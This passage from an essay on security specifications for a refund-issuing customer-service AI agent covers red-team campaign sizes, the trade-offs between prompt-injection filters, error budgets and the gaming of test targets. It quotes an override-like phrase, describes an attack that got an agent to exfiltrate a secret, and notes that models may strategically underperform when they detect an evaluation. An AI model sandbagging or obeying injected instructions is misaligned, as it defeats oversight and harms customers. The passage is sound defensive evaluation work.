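The security requirement then becomes one row among several. The same version of the agent has to pass all of them.

| Property | Measure | Invented target | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Ordinary requests resolved correctly, in a weekly sample of 1,000 | At least 90% | Return to the previous version |
| Uptime | Requests that get a response | 99.9% a month | Pause new features |
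| Latency | Time within which 99% of requests get a first reply | 5 seconds | Add capacity |
| Wrongly blocked requests | Legitimate requests that a safeguard refuses | At most 0.5% | Replace or retune the filter |
| Worst-case refunds | Most the agent can pay in a day for goods that nobody has returned | $20,000 | Software stops further payments |
| Worst-case computing | Most that one conversation can use | $0.50 | Software passes the customer to a human |
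| Security | Upper 95% limit on the share of campaigns that win an unjustified refund | Below 1% | A human approves every refund |

Testing different versions for different rows would hide the trade-offs between the targets, because an agent can get a low attack success rate by doing less work, as *RAISED* (2026) points out.

The uptime and wrongly-blocked rows together allow 0.6% of legitimate requests to fail, so the shop can promise its customers only about 99.4% availability, not 99.9%. It could miss even that if it tests the filter only on easy requests, because a customer may innocently write something that looks like an attack, such as "Ignore my last message and refund the other order." *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, yet blocked about a third of a set of harmless,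 security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary customers, but some of the shop's test requests should be difficult too.

The payment software enforces the limit on refunds. Some customers deserve a refund without returning anything, such as when a parcel never arrives, so the software allows up to 100 such refunds a day of up to $200 each, for a daily maximum of $20,000. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests rule-based controls outside the model and tells designers to work out how they would notice a sudden rise in errors, since they can't rely on the model to detect it. The cap limits losses even from an attack that no tester has thought of. But an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose, and honest customers with lost parcels would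 then have to wait for a human.

### How many campaigns the test needs

By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3/0.01 = 300 independent campaigns without a success (the exact number is 299) to claim a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, also plans a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim of less than 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 as the number needed for a rate below 0.1%.

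At an invented price of $150 per campaign, the two tests would cost about $45,000 and $450,000. Google's *Embracing Risk* shows how to decide whether a stricter target is worth its cost. For example, if a service has $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.09% of that, or $900. By the same method, if the shop faces ten campaigns a month and each successful one costs it $20,000, cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% saves 10 × 0.009 × $20,000 = $1,800 a month. The shop keeps the 1% limit because the stricter test would not pay for itself for many years.

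Requiring no successes at all is also hard on good agents. If attackers succeed in only 0.1% of campaigns, ten times better than the limit, the agent still has a 26% chance of failing the test. A larger test can tolerate a success or two:

| Successes allowed | Campaigns needed to claim a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
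| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The shop must choose a row before the test starts. If it plans 299 campaigns, sees one success and then adds 174 more campaigns, it gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

Some companies may want stronger evidence. Kaur asks how far a clean test should shift a company's belief between two possible success rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. A clean run of 299 campaigns favours the lower rate by only about 4.5 to 1. If releasing an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the company starts out thinking both rates equally likely, it should want odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, which takes 915 clean campaigns.

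All these numbers assume independent trials. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each responding to the last reply, has run one trial. Separate campaigns may not be independent either. If 30 testers run ten each and reuse their favourite tricks, a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same tester makes the 300 campaigns equivalent to about 300/1.9 = 158 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean test is then 1.9%, and the shop would need about 570 campaigns to get back below 1%.

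A clean result also means little if the testers are unskilled. Kaur therefore recommends trying the same attacks on a system known to be vulnerable. The shop could include an undefended copy of the agent in the test without telling the testers. If they rarely break the copy, their failure to break the real agent is weak evidence that it is secure.

Companies rarely publish enough information for such calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. Better reporting takes little extra work. For example, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on a model trained to resist prompt injection, reports 95% confidence intervals beside its main results.

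### Choosing between two filters

The shop can buy one of two filters. Filter A wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests and misses 2% of attacks. Filter B wrongly blocks 0.5% and misses 20%. A wrongful block costs $0.50 on average, and a missed attack costs $20,000, because an attacker who finds a working text can reuse it until the daily cap stops the payments. (Each new attack counts once, however often the attacker reuses it.)

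Let *a* be the number of new attacks per million requests. The expected costs per million requests are then roughly

- Filter A: 1,000,000 × 0.05 × $0.50 + *a* × 0.02 × $20,000 = $25,000 + $400*a*;
- Filter B: 1,000,000 × 0.005 × $0.50 + *a* × 0.20 × $20,000 = $2,500 + $4,000*a*.

They are equal when $22,500 = $3,600*a*, which gives *a* = 6.25.

| New attacks per million requests | Cost with filter A | Cost with filter B |
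|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 3 | $26,200 | $14,500 |
| 6.25 | $27,500 | $27,500 |
| 10 | $29,000 | $42,500 |
| 50 | $45,000 | $202,500 |

Writers on detection often advise keeping false alarms low when attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, and *PromptShield* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prompt injection. The advice is usually good, but how rare attacks must be for it to apply depends on how much harm a missed attack does. In this specification, seven attacks per million requests are enough to justify the filter with ten times as many false alarms.

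Few teams know whether three or ten of every million requests they receive are attacks, and Filter A's alarms would do little to help them find out. If ten were attacks, the filter would block all ten along with about 50,000 legitimate requests, so a reviewer who read 1,000 blocked requests would probably find no attacks.

The choice of filter can also change the attack rate, because B lets through ten times as many attacks as A and so makes the shop a better target. If the shop picks B when it sees three attacks per million requests, it expects to pay $14,500. If attackers find out and the rate rises to ten, it pays $42,500. A shop that doesn't know the rate might instead compare the most it could waste by choosing the wrong filter. Choosing A wastes at most $22,500 per million requests, whereas choosing B wastes $157,500 if there are 50 attacks.

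The break-even point also depends on the cost of a missed attack. The calculation assumes that the agent obeys every attack that gets past the filter. If it obeyed only one in 20, a missed attack would cost $1,000 on average and the break-even point would rise to 125 per million.

Filter A's 5% false positive rate is also ten times the shop's limit on wrongly blocked requests, while filter B just meets the limit. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) recommends judging detectors by how they perform within such a limit. But the shop could run A only on refund requests, since an attacker needs the refund tool to get any money. A would then wrongly block 5% of 40,000 requests, or 0.2% of the total. The cost would fall to $1,000 + $400*a*, which is less than B's at every attack rate. This assumes that A's error rates are the same on refund requests. Other attacks, such as those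 that extract customers' addresses, would go unfiltered. The 0.2% average also hides that one in 20 people with a legitimate refund request would have to wait for a human.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting before responding. The shop might similarly hold a flagged refund for a day and pay it unless something else looks wrong.

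The shop must measure the filters' error rates on its own traffic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on several benchmarks, with each detector's threshold set to give 1% false positives. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark.

One of Liu's benchmarks simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, with attacks hidden in product names. At their usual settings, PIGuard would have stopped 20.9% of the harmless tasks, ProtectAI v2 80.3%, and a detector from Horizon-Labs 1.6%. The Horizon-Labs detector also caught every attack when its threshold allowed 1% false positives. It looks like a much better choice than either of the invented filters, but the attacks were fixed texts, and Liu expects an adaptive attacker to do better.

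### Measures that need no simulated attack

The shop can't run 300 campaigns every week, but it can track some security measures continuously, as it does uptime. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish measures of whether a control is in place, how well it works, how quickly it works and what it does for the organisation. The campaign test shows how well the defences work, while the measures below mostly cover whether they are in place and how quickly staff respond.

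| Measure | Invented target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from the start of a problem to its discovery | Under 4 hours | Leaves out problems that nobody has discovered |
| Average time from discovery to repair | Under 24 hours | A quick patch may not fix the cause |
| Share of components with least privilege | 100% | Gives a harmless component the same weight as the refund tool |
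| Age of the oldest serious unpatched flaw | Under 14 days | Depends on who decides which flaws are serious |

Least privilege means a component can do only what its job requires. The part of the agent that searches the returns policy, for example, should not be able to pay anyone. Least privilege is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, the agent had permission to upload reports to one approved service, and attackers got it to send a secret to that same service. The shop's refund tool needs permission to pay refunds, so its rules also have to check the amount and the recipient.

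The table uses the age of the oldest flaw because an average repair time can hide the flaws that matter most. If the shop fixes 29 flaws in a day each and a harder one in 300 days, the average is about 11 days. While the hard flaw is still open, the average over repaired flaws is only one day, and the team can keep it at one day by never fixing that flaw.

The shop can also calculate the value of faster detection. If staff found a working attack in time to halve the loss to $10,000, the break-even point between the two filters would double to 12.5 attacks per million. To measure detection time without waiting for a real theft, staff could plant a few unjustified refunds to a test account and time how long it takes someone to notice.

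### Whether security can have an error budget

Google uses error budgets to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new features, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Releases continue until the budget runs out. The company then stops them and puts more work into testing. A similar budget for security would treat a certain number of successful attacks per month as acceptable.

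However, every failure counts equally against an error budget. With a 99.9% target and a million requests a month, the shop may fail 1,000 of them. If hijacked refunds counted as failed requests, attackers could take up to $200,000 without exceeding the budget. A single request that made the agent reveal the whole customer list would use a thousandth of it. For an app that stores contacts, Google treats missing profile pictures as an annoyance, but considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the app shows one user's private contacts to another.

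An unused budget is also less reassuring for security than for availability. Google's developers may take more risks when plenty of outage budget remains, which makes sense because users notice outages, but a quarter without known attacks may only mean that nobody noticed them. A team also has less chance to slow down when half its security budget is gone, because an attacker with a working method can use up the whole budget in an hour.

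A budget seems more suitable for small losses that the shop can see and tolerate. The shop could allow $5,000 a month in unjustified refunds, as recorded in the ledger, and stop releases if the total goes above that. It could also let 5% of serious flaws stay open past their deadline, because the team can monitor that figure and act on it. It would allow no leaks of customer data, and one confirmed leak would shut off the agent's access to the data.

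The availability budget can discourage good security decisions. The shop gets about 1,333 refund requests a day, more than its monthly allowance of 1,000 failed requests. An engineer who suspects an attack and turns refunds off for a day would therefore make the team miss its availability target, unless humans could handle the requests. The specification should allow the engineer to turn refunds off without penalty, but still require the team to report the refused requests, since those customers got no refund that day.

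### Gaming the target

Once a release depends on a test, the people who want the release will look for ways to pass, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives suggests. They can do this without cheating. Suppose attackers succeed in exactly 1% of campaigns, and the team orders a new test after every failure without changing the agent. The agent has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The specification should therefore forbid retesting an unchanged agent and require a record of every failed test. A team could also argue that certain attacks are unrealistic, or that a doubtful refund was justified. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a badly designed phishing test can produce a good score while showing little about whether staff would recognise a convincing email.

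Keeping the test secret prevents developers from tuning the agent to it. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. Schroeder and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who collects the data for a measure be different from the person who owns it, though they acknowledge that small organisations may not manage this. But developers need to see a successful attack to fix the weakness, and after that the attack is no longer secret. A secret test may also be too similar to the public ones. Shire and Kim's detector got its near-perfect score on examples it had never seen, because they came from the same collection as its training data.

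Hiring different attackers each time brings in new ideas but makes the results hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates from tests that were not alike. If one team succeeds in three of 300 campaigns in spring and another succeeds in none in summer, the agent may have improved or the second team may be worse. To help tell which, the shop could pay the summer team to attack the spring version too, but this would double the price of the summer test.

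A bad result is harder to overrule if the head of testing reports to the board instead of the product manager. But the head of testing then gets the blame for every theft and none for the customers turned away, and will probably want a stricter filter than the shop needs. The joint table helps only if somebody senior is responsible for all its rows. An outside testing company has an incentive to be too lenient, because it wants the shop to hire it again.

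These precautions make the test more reliable, but the testers may still miss an attack that a real thief would find. The agent may also behave differently during the test. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform when they detect an evaluation, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Customers with names like "Test User 7" and no order history would be easy to spot, so the testers need realistic accounts with old orders, late parcels and the occasional complaint.
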